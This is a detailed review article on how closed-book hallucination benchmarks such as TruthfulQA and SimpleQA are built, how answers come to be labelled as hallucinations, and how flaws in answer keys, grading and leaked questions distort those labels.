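# Closed-book hallucination benchmarks for language models: how they are built and whether their error labels are valid

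## What a closed-book test is and how an answer comes to be called a hallucination

In closed-book question answering, a language model answers factual questions without a search engine or supplied text. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and without outside help, whatever it can state about the world has to come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. A closed-book hallucination benchmark is a set of factual questions with an answer key. Researchers compare a model's answers with the key and report the mismatches, or some of them, as hallucinations, which are roughly false statements that are as fluent as true ones. The mark given to an answer, such as "wrong" or "hallucination", is its error label. Much of the research on detecting and reducing hallucinations depends on these labels, but an answer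 can be marked as an error for reasons that have little to do with hallucination.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, gave closed-book question answering its name. Most question-answering systems at the time were given an article with the question or searched for one, like students in an open-book exam. Roberts and colleagues started from T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in web text, trained it further on questions with their answers, and then tested it on new questions without an article. Larger versions did better. On one set of quiz questions, the score rose from 23.8% for a model with 220 million weights to 42.3% for one with 11 billion, and further training on filling in missing names and dates raised the larger model's score to 51.0%. The best search-based system in their comparison scored 57.9%.

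The test was meant to measure how much knowledge a model had stored. The paper mentions hallucination only in its conclusion, which says that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Other researchers have since used the same kind of test to count hallucinations, often with the same questions.

### Two sets of questions

Many of those questions come from two datasets, and both began as tests of reading. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and attached documents in which a system was supposed to find the answers. People who write quiz questions already know the answer, and Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) point out in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* that these writers leave hints that an ordinary asker would not. For instance,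 a question about the name of L. Frank Baum's Hollywood home also mentions that Baum wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

The second dataset, *Natural Questions* by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, pairs real Google queries of eight words or more with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. About 50 annotators looked for a passage on the page that answered the query and a short answer within that passage, spending an average of 80 seconds per item. Four experts later judged a sample of the short answers and found 51% clearly correct, 33% correct but debatable and 16% wrong. Correct answers also varied. When 25 annotators were asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, they gave 11 distinct correct answers, from "lungs" to a long phrase about valves and arteries.

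Lee and colleagues turned this into the version that closed-book tests commonly use. They kept only questions with short answers, dropped any answer longer than five tokens, and discarded the Wikipedia page paired with each question. The filter may have removed some of the bad answers, but discarding the pages left some questions without a fixed date. The correct answer to "Who is the secretary of state for northern ireland" changes whenever someone new takes office, but the answer key still lists one name.

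### Why test memory when models can search

Most deployed assistants can now look things up, and for short factual questions this works better than relying on memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model whose deployed system includes search, describes a smaller model with search that substantially outperformed a larger one without it. *Search From the Start* (2026) trains a model to issue search queries from the beginning of pretraining (the long first stage of training, on raw text) so that it can fill gaps in its knowledge.

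The AliceAI developers still test short factual questions with search switched off, because a model needs some knowledge of a field to write a good query, and because the difference between its scores with and without search points to facts that the training text lacked or that the model failed to learn. *SynthWorlds* (2025) measures how much memory adds by asking multi-step questions in two versions, one about real entities and one about made-up ones. Without documents, models scored around 20 points on the real version and close to zero on the other. Repeated retrieval with step-by-step reasoning narrowed that gap by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so about half of it or more remained. Memory matters more in some models than in others. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every model gained from seeing a relevant passage, and the small ones gained most.

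Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a search turns up nothing useful, the model must again choose between guessing and admitting it doesn't know. A closed-book score is therefore a poor forecast of how often an assistant with search will be wrong, but it is better evidence of how a model performs when it can rely only on its memory.

### From question to label

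An error label results from six steps, and a decision at any step can change the label. The first step is to choose a question, such as this example from Joshi and colleagues: "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?"

Next, someone fixes the gold answer, the answer that the dataset treats as correct. Here it is "Egypt".

Then a researcher writes the prompt, the text that the model receives. Models often ramble when given only a question, so many prompts begin with few-shot examples, which are solved questions that show the model the expected form. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), whose procedure is typical, used three when testing what a model knew. A prompt for El Alamein might begin with the question of who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird* and the answer "Harper Lee", followed by two more solved questions and then the question about the battle, with its answer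 left blank.

The fourth step is to generate an answer. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different answers. The temperature setting controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. Simhi and colleagues generated one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question, each at most five tokens long. Suppose the model produces "Libya".

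A grader, which can be a person, another model, or a rule, now compares "Libya" with "Egypt". The most common rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it contains the gold answer's wording. "Libya" fails every version of this rule, including the strict one that Roberts and colleagues used. They put both answers in lower case and removed articles, punctuation and extra spaces before comparing them.

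The last step is naming the error. Roberts and colleagues called such an answer incorrect. Simhi and colleagues, who used some of the same datasets, count any answer that differs from the gold answer as a hallucination, although both labels describe the same model behaviour.

Labels then go into further experiments. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, to predict from them whether the answer will be right. Steering changes the activations instead. In the version that Simhi and colleagues used, the researcher averages the activations behind correct answers (F) and behind hallucinated ones (H), and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations E of a new question:

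E′ = E + α(F − H)

The constant α sets the steering strength. Steering supplies no new facts, so the paper argues that if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, the fact must have been in the weights. Errors in the labels affect both methods. If half the answers labeled as hallucinations were correct but unusually worded, the probe would partly be detecting unusual wording.

### Three meanings of the word

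Researchers disagree about what should count as a hallucination in the sixth step. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the word. It entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer without a source, researchers also began to use it for fluent but false statements. The paper shows how these definitions can conflict, using a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model that reads the passage and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address gives a true answer that contradicts its source.

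On the broadest definition, any factual error is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues try to make this precise by requiring every benchmark to specify a reference world (what counts as true), what part of it the model is given, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. In a closed-book test, the reference world is the real one and the model is given none of it. The advantage of this definition is that marking an answer wrong is enough to classify it as a hallucination, provided the answer key is correct. The definition also makes "hallucination rate" mean the error rate among the answers given.

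Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reject that. They define factuality as agreement with the world, and hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model has had access to, either its training data (extrinsic) or the prompt (intrinsic). By these definitions, a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The same is true of a model whose information about the latest Olympics is out of date. They also argue that the distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while giving it documents adds knowledge.

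This is hard to apply because few people outside a developer can inspect the training data, and data of that size will contain contradictory statements on many subjects. Bang and colleagues address the lack of access by building their own tests from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models. Kalai and colleagues add that the dispute would disappear if training data contained only true statements, since no false statement could then have support in it, but real training data also contains false ones.

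A third group reserves "hallucination" for confident invention. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and the later version of their work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds the word "confident" to the definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also requires confidence. It classes a wrong answer given with a stated doubt ("I'm not sure, but maybe Libya") as expressed uncertainty, which at least gives the reader a reason to check. Kim, Gal and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only four said they had done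 so in their own work.

Studies also define "confident" differently. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt. Simhi and colleagues instead score certainty with measures such as the probability that the model gives to its answer tokens. An unhedged answer of "Libya" that was only slightly more probable than "Egypt" is confident by the first definition but uncertain by the second.

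A wrong mark is enough to show a hallucination only under the broadest of these definitions. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a researcher also needs reason to think that the training data contained the answer. To show confident invention, the test has to let the model express doubt and record any doubt it expresses.

### Other explanations of a wrong mark

Even the broadest definition of "hallucination" assumes that the model made an error, and the word does not identify the error's cause. An answer to the El Alamein question can be marked wrong for at least seven reasons. The examples below are invented.

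| Explanation | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key error | The gold answer is wrong, disputed, out of date or not the only correct one. | The key has "Libya", so the model's "Egypt" counts as wrong. |
| Grading error | The answer is right and the grader fails to recognise it. | The model writes "Misr", the Arabic name for Egypt, and exact match rejects it. |
| Forced guess | The prompt or the scoring leaves no room for "I don't know". | The prompt demands one country name and nothing else. A model with no stored answer puts "Libya". |
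| Learned falsehood | The model repeats an error from its training data. | Hundreds of web pages in the training data place the battle in Libya. |
| Failed recall | The weights hold the fact, but this wording does not bring it out. | The model answers "Libya" here and "Egypt" to "Which country was the site of the Battle of El Alamein?" |
| Obedience to or imitation of the prompt | The model follows an instruction or a pattern that calls for a wrong answer. | The solved questions in the prompt all have false answers, and the model continues the series. |
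| Random variation | Another run of the same prompt would have gone differently. | Nine sampled runs out of ten give "Egypt". The researcher recorded the tenth. |

Faults in the key and the grading can account for many of the answers marked wrong. Roberts and colleagues reread 150 answers to Natural Questions that exact match had marked wrong, and judged only 62% of them truly wrong. In 13.3%, the model had given the right answer in other words. In another 13.3%, the key was missing correct answers. For example, when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, the model named a launch pad at Kennedy Space Center, but the key listed only "florida". The remaining 11.3% were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them.

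Simhi and colleagues similarly checked forty supposed hallucinations and found one case in which exact match had been too strict. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Simhi and colleagues had removed questions with long answers, which leaves less room for rewording, and they checked whether the model's answer resembled the gold answer. That tests the grader, but it would miss a correct answer that is absent from the key and doesn't resemble the gold answer, such as a launch pad when the key lists "florida".

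*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) addressed the wording problem by allowing each model to produce only one fixed form of every name. Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. Some of that gain may not come from correct answers that had been marked wrong for their wording, because the restriction also rules out some wrong answers.

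The evidence suggests that random variation explains few wrong answers and that failed recall explains more. Simhi and colleagues ran each question six times with the same prompt, and between 3% and 6% of all questions drew a mixture of right and wrong answers. These made up roughly 7% to 12% of the questions that a model did not always get right. Repeating a prompt therefore seldom corrects a wrong answer, but changing the wording does so much more often. Kim and colleagues took questions that two mid-sized models had answered wrongly and tried about ten rephrasings of each, along with different instructions and decoding settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one attempt produced the right answer.

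They treat such a recovery as a sign that the model can access the fact. The test is lenient because one success among many attempts is enough, and some successes will be luck. Simhi and colleagues make a related distinction between HK−, wrong answers given without the needed knowledge, and HK+, wrong answers given despite having it.

The same experiment also provides evidence about forced guessing. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions drew confident errors under every condition. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share with some expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A question counted toward the second share if the model expressed uncertainty under even one condition, so the shift overstates how often the models would decline in ordinary use.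 Still, most of the errors that had persisted under every condition came from models that would sometimes have expressed uncertainty if given the option. Such an invitation does not always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Learned falsehood and obedience both produce false answers, but the definitions disagree about what to call them. A falsehood from the training data is a hallucination under the broad definition but not under that of Bang and colleagues. A false answer that copies false examples in the prompt is hard to classify under any of the definitions. It contradicts the world but fits the prompt, and the model may have stated it without hedging even though the right answer is stored in its weights. The answer alone does not show whether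 the model learned a falsehood or copied the examples, so a researcher has to ask the question again without the false examples and see whether the answer changes from "Libya" to "Egypt".

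## TruthfulQA: questions that invite a common false belief

Most closed-book tests reuse search engine queries or quiz questions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. A language model's training data probably includes the claim that this brings seven years of bad luck, and the model may repeat it. TruthfulQA became the standard test for this kind of learned falsehood. Many researchers also use it to test for hallucination, although under some definitions of hallucination it measures something else.

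### Writing and marking the questions

The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and superstitions. Lin and colleagues wrote a first batch and tried it on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They dropped the questions that GPT-3 consistently got right over several sampled answers, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. GPT-3 had therefore already made errors on slightly more than half of the test's questions, and this selection lowers its score. Its average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 on the whole test and 0.28 on the untried questions.

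Each question comes with a source and two sets of reference answers, one true and one false. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?" the true set includes cremation and burial in Glendale, California, and the false set includes a freezer and a spot beneath a theme park ride.

In the main version of the test, the model writes a sentence and a person marks it without knowing which model wrote it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" gets full marks for truth. A model could score 100% by always giving that answer, so the evaluators also mark whether each answer is informative. Hedging a false answer does not make it count as truthful. A reply that people use around 10% of their brains gets a truth score of 0.2 even if it opens with "I'm not sure", whereas Kim and colleagues would class it as expressed uncertainty.

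Human marking is slow, so Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, to imitate it. GPT-judge matched the human mark on 91% to 96% of answers from the largest model in each of four families, but on only 80% when a prompt made GPT-3 write in the style of a blog post. It tended to reject true answers that were long or qualified. For example, it rejected a person's reply that the ugly duckling in Hans Christian Andersen's tale grows up to be a swan.

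### The results in 2021

The best model was truthful on 58% of questions and the human participant on 94%. The human figure comes from one person who answered 250 questions with internet access, so it is not a closed-book score. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as the GPT-3 results show.

| GPT-3 version | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
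| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The smallest model was the most truthful of the four under the standard prompt partly because it more often gave uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative (last column) rose slightly between the smallest model and the largest. But evasion can't fully explain why larger models were less truthful, because they also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot decline to answer.

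The record score has a similar weakness. The "helpful" prompt told GPT-3 to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The share of truthful answers nearly tripled, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose by only three percentage points. GPT-3 could avoid many of its false answers when allowed to decline, but there is little sign that it had been withholding true ones. Another prompt, which included three answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist, cut the truthful share to 12.5%. The extra wrong answers are better evidence of GPT-3 imitating the prompt than of what it had learned.

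### Imitative falsehoods

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might state a falsehood. The first is that it may have learned its training text badly. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is actually 152,643. A model that learned the same text better should make fewer such mistakes. The second is that the false answer may have a high likelihood on the training distribution. They call such an answer an imitative falsehood. A larger model trained on more human text should produce more of these falsehoods, which would explain the scores in the table.

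A model might also answer a question wrongly merely because of its odd phrasing, but Lin and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against that. In a second family of models, GPT-Neo/J, which was not used to select the questions, larger models also did worse. Rewording the questions hardly changed the scores. When the researchers changed one to three words to make an ordinary question, larger models did better than smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 gave China as the origin of fortune cookies, which the test counts as false, but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies.

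This is good evidence that the false belief matters and the syntax does not. The evidence about the training data is indirect, since none of the three checks involved examining that data. Whether some answers are errors also depends on how one reads the question. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, which is false in the real world but true in much fiction. Lin and colleagues count only literal truth about the real world, but they did not say so in their standard prompt.

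Whether an imitative falsehood counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. If a model says, without hedging, that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, that is a hallucination under the broad definition and under those that require a plausible and confident error. Bang and colleagues don't count it as one if any part of the training data supports it, and they list TruthfulQA as a factuality benchmark that people often mistake for a hallucination benchmark. Oddly, under their rule a model could give either answer about the mirror without hallucinating, because the web contains both popular myths and articles debunking them.

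The choice of definition also affects experiments. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) chose TruthfulQA as one of three question sets commonly used to test hallucination detectors. Some detectors sample several answers to a question and look for disagreement among them. That makes sense when a model is inventing a date, but a model that has learned a myth thoroughly may repeat it every time. A detector that misses the myth has failed to find a falsehood, but it may still be working as intended on hallucinations as Bang and colleagues define them.

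### Choosing the right option without the question

Lin and colleagues scored the multiple-choice version using the probability that a model assigned to each reference answer separately. Later users commonly showed a model all the options together and asked it to pick one, which lets the model compare them. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by the researcher Alex Turner, showed that comparing the options can reveal the answer. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Three of the four options say it is about drugs, in slightly different words. If only one option can be right, it is presumably the fourth, which says the song is about the loss of innocence in children.

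Turner went through 256 questions. Random guessing would get 22.4% of them right, and GPT-4 scored 60% when it was released. Always choosing the odd one out got 73%. Adding a second rule, which eliminates any option that implies another, raised the theoretical score to 79.6%, though Turner later acknowledged a logical error that may make this slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the two rules without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%. The best published result at the time was 80.8%.

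*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), a reply from the benchmark's creators, pairs each correct answer with one false answer. The false answers were chosen by hand to express the common misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in length and format. The new version has 790 questions, because 27 of the original ones lacked a suitable false answer. The paper also defends the old results, arguing that if the extra options had been helping, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all models scored higher on the new one.

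That argument rules out heavy use of the trick but not occasional use, because the new version is also easier to guess. A model that always chose the odd one out when it didn't know the answer would get about 73% of those questions right in the old version and 50% in the new. If it used the trick on only a third of them and guessed on the rest, it would get about 39% right in the old version. That score would still be inflated, but it would be lower than the model's score on the new version.

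The two options alone can also give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option in the new version without seeing the question, and it succeeded on 83% of pairs. They caution that a model that sees the question does not necessarily rely on such cues. Some of the 83% also reflects real knowledge, since anyone who knows that swallowed watermelon seeds pass through the gut can recognise the true option without the question.

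In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording alone could identify correct answers. A simple classifier that used only six surface features, such as an answer's length and its number of negations and hedges, picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy. Most of its success came from negation. The word "nothing", for example, occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a myth, but they still removed pairs until the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, which left 476 pairs. Fourteen open models kept roughly the same ranking on the smaller set (a rank correlation of 0.915, against an average of 0.961 for random subsets of that size), so these surface features seem to matter little for comparing models.

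Negations and hedges in the answers matter more for probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal representations. Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on nine models, using TruthfulQA's true and false answers, and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer contained the negations and hedges. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly only 26.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Training on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0%, and four of the other eight probes also clearly improved. A probe trained on the full dataset may therefore have learned to detect words like "no" and "nothing" as well as, or instead of, truth.

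### Scores of recent models

The leading models of 2025 were already close to the maximum on the two-option version. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) reports 97.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97.72% for GPT-5 and 97.34% for Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of four questions out of 790 between first and third. Stronger models have appeared since, but they can gain only about two points. The test still identifies weaker models, such as DeepSeek V3 at 84.68%. Scores differed more in a Filipino translation, where GPT-5 kept its score but Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 89.75% and DeepSeek V3 to 57.22%, not far above chance. Part of these drops must reflect how well each model reads Filipino.

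Free-form answers leave more room for error, at least in small models. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, a human annotator checked 297 answers to TruthfulQA questions from three models with seven to nine billion weights and found a hallucination in 30.6% of them. A single false detail counted as a hallucination, which is a stricter standard than choosing the right option from a list. The models had almost the same rate on ordinary trivia, 30.3%, so the questions designed to mislead GPT-3 were no harder for them.

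A low score can also come from answers in the wrong format. *TriEval* (2026) gave Claude Haiku lettered options and told it to reply with one letter. Asked what CERN did in 2012, the model correctly chose option A, the discovery of the Higgs boson, but *TriEval* marked it wrong because it answered in a sentence.

Scores also no longer fall as models get larger. Evans and colleagues report that the most capable models now tend to score highest. They credit part of this to post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and truthful, but scores also seem to rise with size in models without post-training. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of imitative falsehoods, in which a better imitator of human text repeats more myths. Larger models may have learned that a correction usually follows a question about a well-known myth. They may also have seen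 the test questions during training.

### Disputed answers and leaked questions

Lin and colleagues checked their own answer key in two ways. An outside researcher, asked to pick the true one of two reference answers, disagreed with them on 7 of 100 questions. They also had a human participant answer questions and marked 6% of the answers false. They suspected that haste explained some of this, since both people spent under two minutes per question. They estimated that people who had read the instructions would dispute their marking on 2% to 6% of questions. This estimate doesn't account for the 43 questions they rewrote to make them less ambiguous. This much disagreement hardly mattered when models scored below 60%. Now the disputed share could be as large as the best models' error rate, so when one of their answers is marked false, the model may simply disagree with the key.

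Some answers also go out of date. Turner found that 19 of the 256 questions he examined lacked a necessary date, and judged that the answers to about 15 of them could plausibly change. One of these questions is when the most recent pandemic occurred. Bang and colleagues also report incorrect gold answers. In a comment on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of TruthfulQA's authors was "excited for people to make better versions".

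Leakage, by contrast, raises scores. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, and Bang and colleagues attribute the test's saturation to models having been trained on them. The model-sharing company Hugging Face, in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, said that some datasets for training models to follow instructions had included TruthfulQA, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. A model can also benefit without having memorised the exact question. According to Turner, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95.5% on the old multiple-choice version after seeing 256 solved examples in its prompt.

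Evans and colleagues accept that developers may use TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, as a target in post-training, and they don't think this makes the benchmark unhelpful. The higher score reflects a real improvement if the training teaches a model to distrust popular myths in general. But the score will rise just as much if the model only learns what to say about mirrors and watermelon seeds, and the only way to tell which happened is to test it on new questions about other myths.

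## SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified: errors in the answer key

As with TruthfulQA, errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is useful for measuring this effect because its answer key is unusually well documented. OpenAI audited 1,000 of the questions. Google researchers later reduced the full set to 1,000 questions, called SimpleQA Verified, and published one model's score after almost every step of the reduction. These figures make it possible to estimate how many of a model's supposed hallucinations are due to errors in the key.

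### How OpenAI wrote and selected the questions

By 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions were too easy for leading models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which was designed to be harder. OpenAI hired annotators to browse the web and write questions about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

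The rules for writers address several faults researchers had found in Natural Questions. Each question had to have a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" would fail because both Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin are correct, so the writer had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, and writers could not add "as of 2023" instead. Finally, each question had to be answerable at the end of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage.

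The questions also had to be hard for OpenAI's own models. The writer saw answers from four of them, marked each one, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the project, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some easier questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) calls these failures hallucinations, but at that stage the only evidence of a failure was the question writer's judgement. If the writer had the wrong answer in mind, they would mark a model's correct answer as incorrect, and the question could qualify for the dataset as a result.

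A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if a ChatGPT model classified the two answers as different, or if the second annotator thought the answer was disputable or might change. The two annotators' sources also had to include at least two different websites. This procedure should catch most mistakes by a single annotator. It is less likely to catch errors on the web, because two people who read the same wrong date will agree. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

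### The marks and the first scores

A ChatGPT model compares each answer with the gold answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. An answer that names Weghorst but tentatively adds that van Dijk also scored is incorrect too. As in TruthfulQA, a false answer counts as an error even if it is hedged, so the "incorrect" mark does not distinguish confident errors from tentative ones.

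GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined only 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35.0%. To combine the marks into one number, Wei and colleagues take the share of all questions that the model answered correctly (A) and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly (B), and compute their harmonic mean:

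F = 2AB / (A + B)

This gives 38.4% for GPT-4o and 35.0% for Claude. When a model attempts nearly every question, A and B are almost equal, so F is close to plain accuracy.

SimpleQA's questions seem to be hard for models in general, not only for OpenAI's. The writers kept questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, but Claude, which wasn't used in the selection, did no better.

### OpenAI's estimate of the remaining errors

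After finishing the dataset, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 randomly chosen questions to a third annotator. The grader marked 56 of the annotator's answers incorrect, and the researchers read all 56.

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The annotator gave an incomplete answer, such as a year without the month | 7 |
| The annotator contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
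| The question or its gold answer had a real fault | 28 |

Half of the mismatches therefore came from problems with the checking and half from problems with the data. Wei and colleagues put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. With a sample of this size, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 2% to 4%.

Few of the reported faults are plain mistakes. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed; History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A few questions had more than one correct answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a model that gives the year missing from the key is marked wrong even though its answer is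 correct.

The audit would have missed some faults. Wei and colleagues say that their estimate assumes the grader never accepted a wrong answer. The method also detects a conflict between sources only if the third annotator uses a different source from the first two. If the third annotator had taken Nixon's date from the same page as the others, the answer would have matched the key and the question would have passed.

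### How a small error rate grows among the failures

If 3% of a dataset's gold answers are bad, the share can be much higher among the questions that a model got wrong, which are the ones that studies of hallucination mostly use. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have bad gold answers, that a model misses 10% of the other 970, and that the grader always marks the model wrong when the gold answer is bad. The model then has 127 marked errors, of which 97 are real and 30, or 24%, come from bad gold answers.

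In general, if a share k of the gold answers is bad and the model misses a share m of the sound questions, the key's share of the marked errors is

k / (k + (1 − k)m)

The fraction grows as the model improves, because m shrinks and k stays the same. A model that missed only 3% of the sound questions would have 29 real errors and 30 false ones, so about half of its marked errors would be due to mistakes in the answer key.

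A bad gold answer does not always count against the model. A model asked about Lennon's car might give the same wrong year as the key by chance, or because it learned the error from the same web page as the annotators. The last column of the table shows the results if a bad gold answer produces a wrong mark two times in three instead of every time.

| Sound questions missed | Real errors | Key's share if a bad answer always counts against the model | Key's share if it does so two times in three |
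|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 582 | 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 291 | 9% | 6% |
| 10% | 97 | 24% | 17% |
| 3% | 29 | 51% | 41% |

GPT-4o's 2024 results put it near the top row. Bad gold answers could explain only about one in twenty of its errors, so a researcher could reasonably have treated them all as real. The same answer key would be a poor way to collect examples of real errors from a model near the bottom row.

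The share of bad questions also depends on the selection rule. OpenAI used a lenient one, keeping a question if at least one of four answers was wrong. If four models each independently missed 10% of the sound questions, 334 sound questions would pass along with the 30 bad ones, and the bad share would be 8%. If the rule instead required three such models all to fail, only about one sound question in a thousand would pass, and nearly everything left would be bad. Real models tend to miss the same hard questions, so more sound ones would pass this stricter rule. If the three models missed exactly the same questions, the bad share would again be 24%.

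One quick remedy is to recheck only the failures. For the example model that misses 10%, that means reading 127 questions instead of 1,000. This would find every bad gold answer that had lowered the model's score, but it would also bias the score upwards, because nobody would check the questions where a bad gold answer had given the model an undeserved point.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), who worked at Google, cleaned the whole set in *SimpleQA Verified*. They also measured the score of Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro.

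| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, other than for numbers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
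| Resolve conflicting sources for numbers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Haas and colleagues made most of the cuts for reasons other than wrong answers. Where several questions were based on the same web page, they kept only one. They then removed near-duplicates, first by comparing the questions' meanings, using a model that represents each question as a list of numbers, and then by comparing their words. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model with little information about Colombian local history could have lost points for the same gap up to 119 times.

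The next step removed 809 questions because their source pages belonged to publishers who restrict how AI developers use their sites. The change in the score implies that Gemini answered about 53% of these questions correctly, close to its 55% on the questions that stayed, even though the facts are obscure and may appear on very few sites. Gemini had apparently learned many of these facts from other pages, or from the publishers' pages before the restrictions.

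Haas and colleagues then balanced the types of answer. Dates had made up 32.8% of the original answers and names of people 24.1%, so a model that was especially weak on dates would have scored badly overall. This step left 1,218 questions.

SimpleQA Verified checked the gold answers only at this stage, using the original source pages and several models with search. It removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected the gold answer where it could. It also removed questions with numerical answers if the sources differed from the gold answer by more than 5%. The two checks removed 145 questions, or 12% of those left before them.

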